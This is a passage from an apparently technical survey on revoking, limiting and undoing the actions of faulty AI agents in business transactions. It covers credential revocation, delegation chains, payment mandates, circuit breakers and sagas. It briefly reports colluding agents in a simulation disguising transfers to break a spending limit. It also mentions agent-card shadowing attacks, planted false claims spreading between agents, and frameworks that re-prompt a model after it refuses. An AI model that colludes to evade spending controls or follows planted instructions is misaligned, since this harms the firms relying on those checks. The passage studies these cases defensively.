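Websites have dealt with revocation on a far larger scale than agents have. A secure website shows the browser a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's domain name. If a thief steals the key, the issuer revokes the certificate. At first, issuers published lists of all revoked certificates. Later, browsers could ask about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Looker and colleagues write that the lists scaled poorly and that OCSP revealed to a third party which website the user visited. With OCSP stapling, the website fetches the answer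 and passes it to the browser, but that answer is less up to date.

Browsers usually failed open, loading the page even if no OCSP answer came. The Google engineer Adam Langley argued in 2012 that this made the check useless against the attacks that mattered, because an attacker who can intercept a user's traffic and impersonate a website can also block the OCSP answer. The checks were also slow, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. Chrome moved to a short built-in list of revocations instead.

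*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Yabing Liu et al., 2015) found that issuers had revoked 8% of the certificates that websites served. In tests of 30 combinations of browser and operating system, browsers often did not check for revocation, and mobile browsers never did. Chrome's built-in revocation list covered 0.35% of all revocations.

Certificate owners were also slow to revoke, and a faster protocol would not have helped with that delay. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug exposed the secret keys of many web servers. Liang Zhang and colleagues found in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) that more than 87% of the vulnerable certificates were still unrevoked three weeks after the disclosure, and that revocations dropped sharply at weekends.

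These measurements are more than ten years old, and some browsers have improved. Since 2025, desktop Firefox has regularly downloaded a compressed record of all revocations, which works much like a status list. But the industry has mostly turned to shorter certificate lifetimes. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, in which issuers and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate, then 398 days, to 200 days in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and now offers certificates that last about six days.

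Six days is still far too long for an agent, because the restocking agent could place 86,400 orders in that time. But the delay that made OCSP unpopular matters much less in a purchase. People notice when every web page loads 300 milliseconds later, while a supplier can easily wait that long before accepting an order for 40,000 euros. It is therefore realistic for suppliers to check whether a credential has been revoked before each large order, even though browsers gave up on the equivalent check.

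### When the check gets no answer

Under Richer's "OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection", a server that can't determine a token's state should report it as inactive. This doesn't help a supplier that can't reach the server. If the supplier fails open, accepting credentials it can't check, anyone who can block its connection to the server can keep using a revoked credential, as with OCSP. If it fails closed, rejecting those credentials, an ordinary outage stops its sales.

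As with leases, the rule can differ for each action. The supplier could let each customer place up to 500 euros of orders during an outage, so that it knows its largest possible loss in advance. It should generally accept cancellations, because a genuine cancellation is free before cutting starts and refusing it would cause a loss of 6,000 euros. The buyer can give its agent separate tokens for ordering and cancelling, so that the agent can still cancel after its ordering token is revoked.

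### Identifying the agent

The carrier's systems don't recognize a token for the supplier's ordering system. Chan and colleagues point out that OAuth tokens can't link an agent's activity across different counterparties, or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an earlier paper by Chan and different co-authors, proposes giving each instance of an AI system its own identifier. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools. With these identifiers, the supplier could refuse the buyer's faulty agent and still deal with other customers who use the same software.

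An identifier can also carry certificates, such as one stating that a human reviews the agent's actions. These need to be revocable too, because claims about how an agent will behave may become outdated as it keeps running. The certifier may also do a poor job. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Edelman of TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites. Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

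A2A has a modest version of this in its signed agent cards. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that orders go to the attacker. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, but not that the signer is a firm the buyer wants to deal with, so the buyer has to know beforehand which key belongs to the real supplier. The supplier can withdraw a card by removing the signing key from its published set, but a client that has stored the key will keep accepting the card until it fetches the set again.

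A2A has no standard registry where the buyer could look up the supplier's key. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), by Ken Huang, Vineeth Sai Narajala and colleagues, proposes one modelled on the internet's domain name system, which would tie each agent's name to a certificate. Removing an agent from such a registry would stop new customers from finding it, but existing customers would still have its address.

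### When the parent loses its authority

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues extend OAuth with separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation between them, so the buyer can withdraw one agent's delegation and keep its own account. The case is harder when an agent passes its authority on, for example when the buyer's agent hires a sourcing agent from another firm, which hires a third agent to negotiate prices. South also edited *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper that describes existing standards as workable for agents within one organisation's systems but much less so for delegation across several.

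Under OAuth's token exchange standard, an agent can pass on authority by swapping its token for a new one, often with narrower permissions, that another agent can use. Michael Jones and colleagues, who wrote the standard in 2020, state that the exchange creates no tight link between the two tokens. Whether revoking the first also ends the second depends on the implementation. Within one authorisation server, the cascade that Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend covers tokens from the same grant. If the sourcing agent's token comes from a different firm's server, neither standard requires that server to act on the buyer's revocation.

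The new token can at least record its history in a field that lists which agent acts for which. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, object that this field names the agents but not the limits on each one, and that the server writes it without a signed confirmation from the delegating agent. They propose a fuller record, and the supplier would also check the status of the agents' identifiers.

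Designers have suggested several ways to make a revocation reach the descendants:

- The supplier can check every link in the chain. This is thorough, but a chain of four agents needs four checks for each order.
- A child's credential can depend on regular signs of life from its parent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes such a system, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, which limits the "zombie window" in which a child continues after its parent has lost its authority.
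- The agents can work without holding credentials. In designs that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews, a custodian keeps the credentials, checks each request and carries it out. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, likewise hides the underlying tokens from agents and adds cascading revocation in real time.

A custodian that holds the account keys can stop an agent fastest because no other party has to learn of the revocation. In transactions between firms, though, the firms have to trust the custodian with the keys to all their accounts, and its failure would halt activity on every account.

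A cascading revocation can also disable agents that should stay active. Suppose a carrier and a supplier have each authorised the same agent to track a truck. If the carrier withdraws its permission, the agent should keep working under the supplier's. *VERA* (2026) therefore revokes only the delegation from one party to another, and keeps an agent active as long as another valid chain of delegations leads to it. It also requires the system to calculate the joint effect of simultaneous revocations. If the system evaluated the carrier's and supplier's withdrawals separately, it would find one valid permission remaining in each case and leave the agent active, even though the agent had lost both.

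When a sourcing agent works for two manufacturers and one withdraws the agent's authority, the agent may keep running for the other but must stop ordering for the first. Each permission therefore has to name the customer or the order as well as the agent.

None of these schemes has become the standard. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) alone cites several Internet-Drafts on agent identity and delegation. In *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026) argue for applying existing standards instead of defining new protocols. Kumar's *DAAP* (2026) sets rules for how agents use OAuth and leaves payments and event delivery to other specifications. The choice of scheme also affects firms further down the chain, because a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it, according to a proof summarised in *The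 Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

### Payment mandates and card tokens

Revoking an agent's access to the supplier does not necessarily withdraw its permission to pay. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), that permission is a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy. A cart mandate covers one exact purchase, and an intent mandate lets the agent buy later within set limits. The supplier's agent may already hold a signed mandate for 40,000 euros when the buyer revokes its agent's access tokens. If the payment provider checks only the signature and expiry, it will still pay.

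The message formats that Google published with AP2 in September 2025 include an expiry time for carts and intent mandates but no field for revocation. Because mandates are signed credentials, an issuer could assign each one a position on a status list, which the payment provider could check just before moving the money. Until the parties agree on such a check, the buyer should keep mandates short-lived. A mandate for one order needs to last only minutes, but one that lets an agent wait a month for a lower price exposes the buyer for the whole month.

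Card networks have an easier task because every card payment passes through them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in April 2025, gives an agent a token that stands in for the card number and works only for that agent. The card's issuer can suspend or delete the token without replacing the card, and the agent's next payment then fails. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets shops recognise approved agents. An agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signature against a directory of approved agents' keys. Removing a key from the directory stops shops from recognising the agent once their stored copies of the key expire, but it does not cancel the card. Under either system, recovering money already paid requires a refund.

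### Accepted orders and new names

Since revocation doesn't stop an order the supplier has already accepted, the supplier should check the agent's status again just before minute 30. If the buyer revoked the credential at minute 20, the second check saves 6,000 euros. It takes less than a second, so it doesn't delay good orders the way a pause for approval would. The carrier could do the same before the truck leaves. The supplier and the carrier would both have to agree with the buyer that a revoked credential puts open orders on hold, since a buyer may revoke a credential for routine reasons and still want its parts.

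The buyer may still owe money for orders placed after the revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority but, at common law, does not by itself end its ostensible authority, the appearance of authority on which others may rely. A principal that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. Up to 600 orders from the restocking agent could therefore bind the buyer if the supplier checked tokens offline and had no other warning. Whether an entry in a public registry counts as notice to everyone depends on legislation. A buyer can reduce the doubt by agreeing with its suppliers that a status list or a pushed event counts as notice.

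An operator can also get around a revocation by registering the same faulty agent under a new identifier. Chan and colleagues mention a person who allegedly defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by creating many fake accounts to stream artificially generated music. They propose identity binding, which verifies a legal person, such as a company, and links the agent to it. The supplier could then refuse every agent of the buyer, whatever identifier it used. The identity need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only when needed, for example in a lawsuit. A leak could still expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a determined fraudster can get around the binding by setting up a new company.

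If the buyer rents its agent from a software company, the supplier also needs to know who operates it, because a fault in that company's system could reach the supplier again through the company's other customers.

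## Circuit breakers and bulkheads for each counterparty

A circuit breaker is software that a firm runs on its own connection to a counterparty, and it cuts that connection when failures exceed a set limit. Unlike stop signals and revoked credentials, it works without other firms having to act. The supplier can keep a separate breaker for each carrier it books and each customer it serves, so a fault at one of them doesn't interrupt business with the rest.

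### The three states

Michael Nygard popularised the idea in his book *Release It!* (2007), borrowing the name from the switch that cuts off a household's electricity before the wiring overheats. resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker* describes a current version for Java programs, which works as follows:

1. While the breaker is closed, all calls go through. The breaker records each outcome in a window that covers the last *N* calls or the last *N* seconds.
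2. When the share of failures in the window reaches a threshold, the breaker opens. It can't open before the window contains a minimum number of calls.
3. While the breaker is open, it rejects every call at once.
4. After a waiting time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. If their failure share is below the threshold, it closes. Otherwise it opens again.

By default, the breaker opens when the failure rate over the last 100 calls reaches 50%, once it has recorded at least 100 calls. It then waits 60 seconds before allowing 10 trial calls. A second threshold applies to slow calls, so the breaker can open before a struggling system stops answering. A record-only mode lets a firm measure false alarms before it starts blocking anyone.

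Suppose the supplier sends a carrier two price enquiries a second. The carrier's system hangs, and each enquiry fails after 60 seconds without an answer. The supplier sends the 50th enquiry 25 seconds after the hang begins, and it fails 60 seconds later, so the default breaker opens 85 seconds after the fault began. By then the supplier's own system may be in trouble too.

### Bulkheads and Little's law

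An unanswered enquiry occupies a slot in the supplier's system, such as a connection or a worker program, until it ends. Little's law gives the average number of occupied slots:

*slots in use = requests per second × seconds per request*

At 2 requests a second, a carrier occupies 6 slots if each request takes 3 seconds and 120 if each takes 60 seconds.

Suppose the supplier has 60 slots and sends enquiries at this rate to five carriers, so it normally uses 30. When one carrier hangs, its enquiries fill all the spare slots within 18 seconds, before the breaker has any timeouts to count. A bulkhead, named after the walls that confine a leak to one part of a ship, prevents this by capping each carrier at 12 slots.

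| | No cap | Cap of 12 slots per carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Slots the hanging carrier occupies | 36 after 18 seconds, and more later | 12 |
| Enquiries refused for the hanging carrier | Nearly 60% | 90% |
| Enquiries refused for the four healthy carriers | Nearly 60% | About 1% |

These are long-run averages for a system that refuses requests when it has no free slot. The healthy carriers lose about 1% even with the cap because enquiries arrive irregularly and sometimes fill all 12 slots.

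The cap also slows the breaker. The hanging carrier now receives only 12 enquiries a minute, so collecting 50 failures takes about five minutes. A shorter window opens the breaker sooner but makes accidental openings more likely. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5% of calls to language models returned errors. If a healthy carrier's agent has the same error rate and the errors are independent, a window of 10 calls opens the breaker needlessly about five times a day. With a window of 20 calls, this happens less than once a year, and the breaker still opens about 65 seconds after the carrier hangs.

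The same law applies to orders. If a customer normally places one order every four hours and each takes eight hours to finish, it has two in progress on average. A cap of four orders in progress would have blocked the buyer's fifth repeated order, at minute 16, and limited the total to 160,000 euros instead of 360,000.

### Faults that look like successes

An ordinary breaker would not have opened for those repeated orders, because each was valid and the supplier's system accepted it. Even if every order had counted as a failure, the breaker would have taken more than six hours to reach its default minimum of 100 calls, and by then the orders would have been worth 4 million euros.

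*OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far different kinds of error spread through pipelines of three to seven stages. In 750 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the experimenters planted one error in the first stage. Hidden errors, such as polluted context or conflicting outputs, corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in the shortest pipeline and 4.67 in the longest. Errors in calling a tool, which are the kind a standard breaker counts, corrupted none, because the agent redid the calculation without the tool.

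A breaker for agents therefore needs triggers based on the content or consequences of a request. The limits in this table are invented.

| Trigger | Example | Repeated orders stop at | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value committed | More than 100,000 euros from one customer in an hour | Third order, minute 8 | Large genuine orders |
| Repetition | Same part and quantity three times in an hour | Third order, minute 8 | An agent that varies the quantity |
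| Independent check | The buyer's purchase records show the parts already on order | Second order, minute 4 | Records with the same fault |
| Running cost | Spending on the language model passes a daily limit | No effect | Harmful actions that cost little to compute |
| Unusual request | The order differs from the customer's past orders | Depends on the check | Genuine changes in demand |

A half-open breaker normally tests for recovery by sending real calls. But a trial order for custom parts costs money, and the supplier's acceptance of it would not show whether the buyer's stock database is correct. The trial should be a small order that a person checks against the stock on the shelves.

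#### Value committed

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that belong to one firm and react to the same price alert. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per order, and the firm tolerates a total exposure of $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. Every order stayed within its limit, but the agents' combined exposure exceeded the firm's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times the limit.

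When a circuit breaker halted the fleet once observed losses reached the limit, final losses were 1.03 times the limit if the breaker observed them instantly, and 2.2 times if it observed them after a delay as long as the burst of buying. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose instead a shared ledger that reserves 52% of the price from the budget before each purchase and blocks the purchase if the budget would run out. That amount covers the unrecoverable loss in 95% of cases. With the ledger, losses stayed at about half the limit regardless of the fleet's size.

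The ledger admitted only 14% of the purchases in the burst, and once the budget was gone, routine orders also had to wait for the next period. The ledger also depends on correct charges. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, the fleet broke the limit in 77% of runs. These results come from a simulation whose loss figures the two researchers chose, but they are a good reason to check an order's value before it leaves. Such checks can also block many requests. *APEX* (2026) tested spending rules for agents that pay for online services. The rules cut total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the rules blocked those over budget.

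#### Loops and running costs

*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an analysing agent and a verifying agent caught in a loop with no exit. The loop cost $47,000, when a bounded run should have cost less than $50. Such defects seem uncommon in published code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) confirmed 68 of them in 47 of 6,549 agent projects.

*The Harness Effect* (2026) reports on a system for running company agents whose breaker halts a model after three byte-identical tool calls fail. This wouldn't catch the repeated orders, which succeed and probably carry different order numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests computing a short fingerprint of each action and checking for repeats among recent ones, whether or not they failed. For purchases, the fingerprint should cover the part, quantity and delivery address but leave out the order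 number. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) goes further, with a rule that stops agents from revising a text after two successive changes barely alter its meaning.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Khan points out that software breakers that track spending react only after the agent has paid for a call. Parallel work makes this worse, because three sub-agents that each read a remaining budget of 50,000 euros at the same moment can each order parts for 40,000. In Khan's test of this kind of race, sub-agents sharing an uncoordinated counter exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, but they never did when only one could use the counter at a time.

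### When a trigger is accurate enough

Triggers for unusual requests can raise mostly false alarms when faulty requests are rare. Suppose the supplier receives 10,000 orders a day from customers' agents, and 10 of those orders are faulty. If a check misses 10% of the faulty orders and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, it flags 9 faulty orders and about 200 good ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are right.

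| Faulty orders | Good orders flagged | Alarms per day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 209 | 4% |
| 1% | 2% | 288 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 19 | 47% |

Catching every faulty order would still leave only 10 genuine alarms out of 210, or about 5%. When faults are rare, this share depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the proportion of faults caught.

Whether 4% is good enough depends on what the breaker does when it trips. There are about 22 false alarms for each correct one, so if a correct alarm saves 6,000 euros of wasted cutting, the response to each false alarm can cost at most 270 euros. Asking the customer to confirm the order costs less than that, but refusing all of a good customer's orders for an hour probably costs more.

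The supplier can also wait for several alarms. Suppose it checks each customer's orders in groups of five and trips the breaker when the check flags at least three. If false alarms are independent, a group of good orders has a 0.008% chance of tripping the breaker, which happens about once a week across all customers. A group of faulty orders has a 99% chance. But at least three faulty orders get through before the breaker trips, and a single mistake, such as a misread drawing, never trips it. False trips are also probably more common than this estimate, because false alarms can cluster. For example, a customer that starts a new product line may place five unusual orders in a row.

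### Blocking errors between agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, come closest to testing a semantic breaker. They planted one false claim in groups of agents working on a joint task, often disguised as a compliance or security notice. Their defence splits messages into single claims, checks them, and blocks or rolls back the false ones. Without any defence, 2.2% of runs ended free of the planted error. With checking but no blocking, the figure was 3.1%, although this version used the most computation in that comparison. The complete defence kept 89% to 94% of runs free of it, depending on its strictness.

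Two rival defences that blocked whole messages or whole routes kept 79% and 76% of runs clean, but only 11% and 16% of runs gave a result that was both clean and usable. A breaker that cuts off a whole counterparty is just as coarse. Separate breakers for orders, price enquiries and cancellations seem better, because the supplier can then refuse a faulty agent's orders and still let it cancel earlier ones.

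Xie and colleagues' defence read every message in a single system, whereas the supplier sees only its own correspondence. This matters because an error can spread through agents that work correctly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) models the early spread as *R = k × p*, where *k* is the number of agents that read a message and *p* is the probability that each acts on it and passes it on. If 20 firms' agents read a false price and each does so with probability 0.1, *R* is 2 and the error grows. One firm's breaker protects that firm but lowers *R* only to 1.9. More than half of the firms would have to block the message to bring *R* below 1.

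### Breakers in agent gateways

An agent gateway is a program that sits between agents and the servers they call. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that gateways centralise routing, access control and monitoring for MCP servers, which makes them a natural place to put breakers and bulkheads. Microsoft (2026) released an open-source toolkit in April that checks every agent action against a firm's rules before it runs, in under 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of actions. The toolkit's reliability package, Agent SRE, includes a three-state breaker, a spending limit for each task, and tests that inject faults.

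Many products use the term "circuit breaker" for something simpler. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), it means a fixed limit of three rounds of tool calls per question, with no half-open state. In a simulated factory, this limit cut the average number of calls from 11 to 4, and none of the 24 checked answers changed factually. A fixed limit suits questions, which are over once answered, but a trading relationship needs a way to resume after an interruption.

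A firm also has to test its breaker. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending limits for agents, reports a defect in its own enforcement code that occurred while everything an operator could inspect looked correct. It recommends deleting the enforcement code to see whether any check fails. For the buyer, one such check is to send a harmless order above the limit and confirm that the gateway refuses it.

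### Retries that multiply the load

An open breaker returns an error, and software often responds to errors by trying again. If a request fails with probability *p* and the caller retries up to *n* times, the average number of attempts is

*1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ*

With a failure probability of *p* = 0.5 and up to three retries, a caller makes an average of 1.875 attempts per request. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) shows that these factors multiply along a chain. If three services in a row fail half their requests and each caller retries up to three times, the last service can receive up to 6.6 times its normal load.

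In Mehan and Saluja's simulation of a five-service online shop, with 60% of requests failing at three of the services, retries lowered the success rate from 55.4% to 41.5%. Retries increased the load by only 34%, far below the theoretical limit, because full queues rejected requests. A circuit breaker kept the load normal and the success rate close to what it was without retries. Mehan and Saluja recommend at most three attempts, with pauses that grow longer and vary randomly. Only 1 of the 113 retry settings they found in public Python projects randomized the pauses. They also propose a retry budget, which limits the total number of retries and shrinks when a service reports that it is overloaded.

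With agents, the language model may decide whether to retry. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent frameworks that all leave this decision to the model, within limits of 25 to 40 steps. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that frameworks can also mistake a model's refusal for a recoverable error and keep prompting it to try again. When the supplier's breaker refuses an order, it should therefore return an error that marks the refusal as deliberate and specifies when the buyer may try again. The buyer should enforce that wait in ordinary code.

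### Diverted orders and breakers that open together

When one breaker opens, traffic often moves to other suppliers. Suppose three suppliers each run at 60% of capacity and share the same customers. If one drops out, the other two run at 90%. If another then fails, the last receives orders for 180% of its capacity. Bulkheads at the remaining suppliers limit the damage, but the buyer's agent also needs a rule for when to stop looking for alternatives. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) tests a router that either finds a working alternative or reports that none is left. It handled all 19 test scenarios correctly, while a fixed workflow failed silently in three.

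Diversion is worse when the buyer is at fault. After the first supplier's breaker refuses the repeated orders, the buyer's agent may send them to a second supplier, whose breaker has no record of problems with that agent. Only the buyer can prevent this, by setting a budget like Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's that covers all its suppliers together.

Many firms may also open their breakers at the same time, whether because of a real fault, a shared defect in their detection software or a deliberate provocation. If 200 customers cut off a supplier at once and all use resilience4j's default settings, up to 2,000 trial calls can arrive together a minute later. The supplier may fail under this load, which would reopen every breaker. If each customer instead waits a random time between 60 and 120 seconds, the calls arrive at about 33 a second. Mehan and Saluja also favour gradual throttling over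 a switch that is either open or closed, because throttling avoids these swings.

Random waits don't help if the agents respond to the same input in the same way. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed public test records in which different agents encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them carried out the same external action. Firms that use the same model and the same anomaly detector should expect their breakers to open at the same time, so each firm would benefit from basing at least one trigger on its own data.

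### Transactions left half finished

A breaker can open after the buyer's agent has sent an order but before the confirmation arrives, when the supplier may already be preparing the parts. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that if the first attempt succeeded without the agent's knowledge, a retry duplicates the action. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique code that the buyer attaches to the order and reuses on every retry so the supplier recognises the repeat.

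Agents don't always reuse the right key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and a second, unsuitable one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the second was called a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was called an "Alternative key string". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 made no mistakes. The buyer can avoid the risk altogether by letting ordinary code attach the key.

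For payments, *AI-GRACE* (2026) proposes holding unclear cases until someone has reconciled the records, and blocking new commitments while a required control is unavailable. The buyer's breaker should therefore block new orders but let status queries and cancellations through. Otherwise, the buyer can't find out whether the supplier has accepted the order until the breaker closes. If that takes more than 30 minutes, the supplier will already have started sawing.

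## Sagas and compensating transactions in multi-agent workflows

When a purchase stops halfway, the firms must either finish it or offset the steps they have already taken. Database researchers developed a method for this in the 1980s, and researchers have since based several undo systems for agents on it.

### From one long transaction to a saga

A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing. It locks the records the transaction uses until the transaction ends, and if something fails, it restores the old values. This works well for a bank transfer that takes milliseconds, but a transaction that runs for hours blocks everyone else who needs the same records. It is also more likely to run into a crash or a deadlock, in which two transactions each wait for a record that the other has locked. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks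 grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so a transaction that uses twice as many records would cause 16 times as many deadlocks.

Their solution is to split the long transaction into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and call the whole sequence a saga. Each step is an ordinary transaction that releases its locks when it finishes. Each step except the last also has a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

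*T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ*

*T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁*

A saga either completes or fails after some step *j*. If it fails, the database rolls back any unfinished step in the usual way, and the system then compensates for the finished steps, starting with the latest.

A compensating transaction undoes the effect of an earlier transaction while keeping changes that others have made since. Suppose a supplier has 10 metal bars. The buyer's order reserves 4 and another customer's order reserves 2, which leaves 4. If the buyer's order fails, the compensation should add 4 bars to the current count, for a total of 8. Restoring the old value of 10 would erase the other customer's reservation. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the similar example of an airline seat, where a cancellation should subtract one from the current number of reservations.

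### Backward recovery, forward recovery and the pivot

Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system restarts from a save-point, a stored copy of the saga's state, and completes the missing steps. A system can combine the two. If a saga has a save-point after T₂ and crashes during T₄, the system discards the unfinished T₄, runs C₃, then repeats T₃ and T₄.

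Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that a saga with a save-point before every step needs no compensating transactions if nobody may abort it and every step succeeds after enough attempts. They suggest this approach for jobs such as calculating the interest on every account at a bank.

A purchase usually requires the system to be able to undo some steps and retry others. Software developers now commonly divide a saga's steps into three groups. Compensatable steps come first, while the system can still undo everything. The pivot step comes next, and once it succeeds, the saga runs to its end. The remaining steps are retriable, which means the system repeats them until they succeed.

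The pivot resembles a commit point, but the designer chooses where to put it. The supplier could still abandon the parts after cutting starts, at a cost of 6,000 euros. If the designer makes cutting the pivot, the supplier instead finishes the parts and retries any later step that fails.

Compensations need idempotency keys, as orders do. Without a key, a program that crashes just after requesting a 40,000-euro refund may request it again, and the buyer gets back 80,000 euros. People can also create duplicate requests. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*, an engineering blog post, describes a traveller who retries a failed trip booking and may book every part of it twice.

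Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. If a network delay holds up the truck booking, the carrier may receive the cancellation first. The carrier should record the cancellation and refuse the booking when it arrives. If it ignores the cancellation because it has no such booking yet, it will accept the booking later and the truck will make the trip.

### Orchestration and choreography

In an orchestrated saga, one program calls each step, records the result and triggers the compensations if a step fails. The supplier's agent could run the purchase this way, booking the truck, requesting the payment, starting the saw and, after a failure, cancelling the truck. In a choreographed saga, the participants react to each other's messages. If the payment fails, the payment provider announces it, and the supplier and the carrier, who both listen for such announcements, each undo their own step.

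An orchestrator's log shows which compensations are still outstanding. But the orchestrator has to know all the participants and be able to call their cancellation functions, and firms may not want to give another firm this access. Choreography leaves each firm in charge of its own systems, but no firm has the complete list of steps, so if the carrier misses the announcement, no other participant is responsible for noticing.

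Delegation over A2A mixes the two. Each firm's agent orchestrates a small saga with the agents it has hired and reports the result to its own client. The supplier's agent treats cancelling the truck as a single compensation, even if the carrier must cancel a haulier to do it. This nesting goes beyond Garcia-Molina and Salem's original design, which allowed only two levels, the saga and its steps.

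### The purchase when payment fails

Suppose the supplier does not request payment until minute 90, and the payment provider declines the request because the buyer's account has too little money. The supplier's agent then compensates for the three finished steps, from the bottom of this table to the top.

| Finished step | Compensation | What is restored | What someone pays for | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
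| Accept the order, minute 0 | Cancel the order | The supplier's production schedule | Nothing | Nothing |
| Book the truck, minute 0 | Cancel the booking | The carrier's free truck | 360 euros cancellation charge | Nothing |
| Start cutting, minute 30 | Stop the saw | The saw, for other work | Nothing | 6,000 euros of metal and machine time |

The payment needs no compensation because no money has moved. The total cost is 6,360 euros regardless of how the contract divides it, the same as dropping the order at minute 90 without a saga. A saga ensures that nobody overlooks the truck, but it doesn't reduce the cost of undoing the order.

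A better order of steps does. The supplier could arrange them like this:

1. The supplier accepts the order and books the truck. It can still cancel both.
2. At minute 20, the payment provider reserves 40,000 euros in the buyer's account. It can still release the money.
3. At minute 30, the supplier starts cutting. This is the pivot.
4. The payment provider transfers the reserved money and tries again if the network fails.
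5. The carrier delivers the parts. If its truck breaks down, the supplier books another.

If the buyer's account doesn't have enough money, the reservation fails at minute 20, and undoing the first step costs nothing. But the reservation must last until the transfer. If it ends sooner, the transfer can fail permanently after the supplier has cut the metal.

Compensating strictly in reverse order can also cost money. Suppose the payment fails at minute 58 in the original arrangement, and stopping the saw safely takes three minutes. If the supplier's agent waits for the saw to stop before it cancels the truck, it cancels one minute after the free hour ends and owes the carrier 360 euros. The agent could do both at once, since neither compensation depends on the other. Garcia-Molina and Salem's rules for parallel sagas permit this if the supplier handles the truck booking and the cutting as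 separate processes. Each process compensates for its own steps in reverse order, and must finish doing so before the process that started it compensates for any steps taken before that start.

### Decisions based on an unfinished saga

Sagas avoid long locks by giving up isolation, the property that hides a transaction's unfinished work from everyone else. Other parties can see that unfinished work and act on it.

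Suppose the buyer's order reserves so much metal that the supplier's free stock falls below its minimum, so the supplier's restocking agent orders 5,000 euros of metal from a steel merchant. At minute 20 the buyer's payment reservation fails, and the saga cancels the order. The supplier's stock record is correct again, but the supplier now has metal on the way that it doesn't need. The saga can't undo that purchase because it was never one of the saga's steps. Even within one saga, Garcia-Molina and Salem don't require the system to undo a step just because it read data from a parallel step that is being undone.

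The supplier has several ways to prevent this:

- It can mark the metal as "pending" until the payment provider has reserved the money, and have the restocking agent ignore pending orders. In slides on sagas for software developers, Chris Richardson (2017) uses such a mark, so that an order stays "PENDING" until the shop has reserved the customer's credit. It works only if every program that reads the stock record respects the mark.
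- The restocking agent can check the stock again just before it buys. This shortens the period in which an order can mislead it but doesn't eliminate it.
- The supplier can reduce the stock figure only when cutting starts. But then two customers' orders may claim the same bars.

An audit run in the middle of a saga can also miss money that one step has withdrawn and a later step has not yet paid out. Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend recording such sums in the database as money in transit and making sure every program that needs the full total includes them.

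### The first undo systems for agents

In a classic saga, a programmer writes the steps and their compensations in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so an undo system has to find the right compensation for a sequence nobody planned.

The Gorilla Execution Engine (GoEX) is an early system that lets an agent act first and gives the user a way to reverse the action or limit the damage. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code before it runs. For a call to an online service, GoEX looks up the reverse call in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. The aim is for the model to be "wrong at most once" for each kind of call. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the calls in it.

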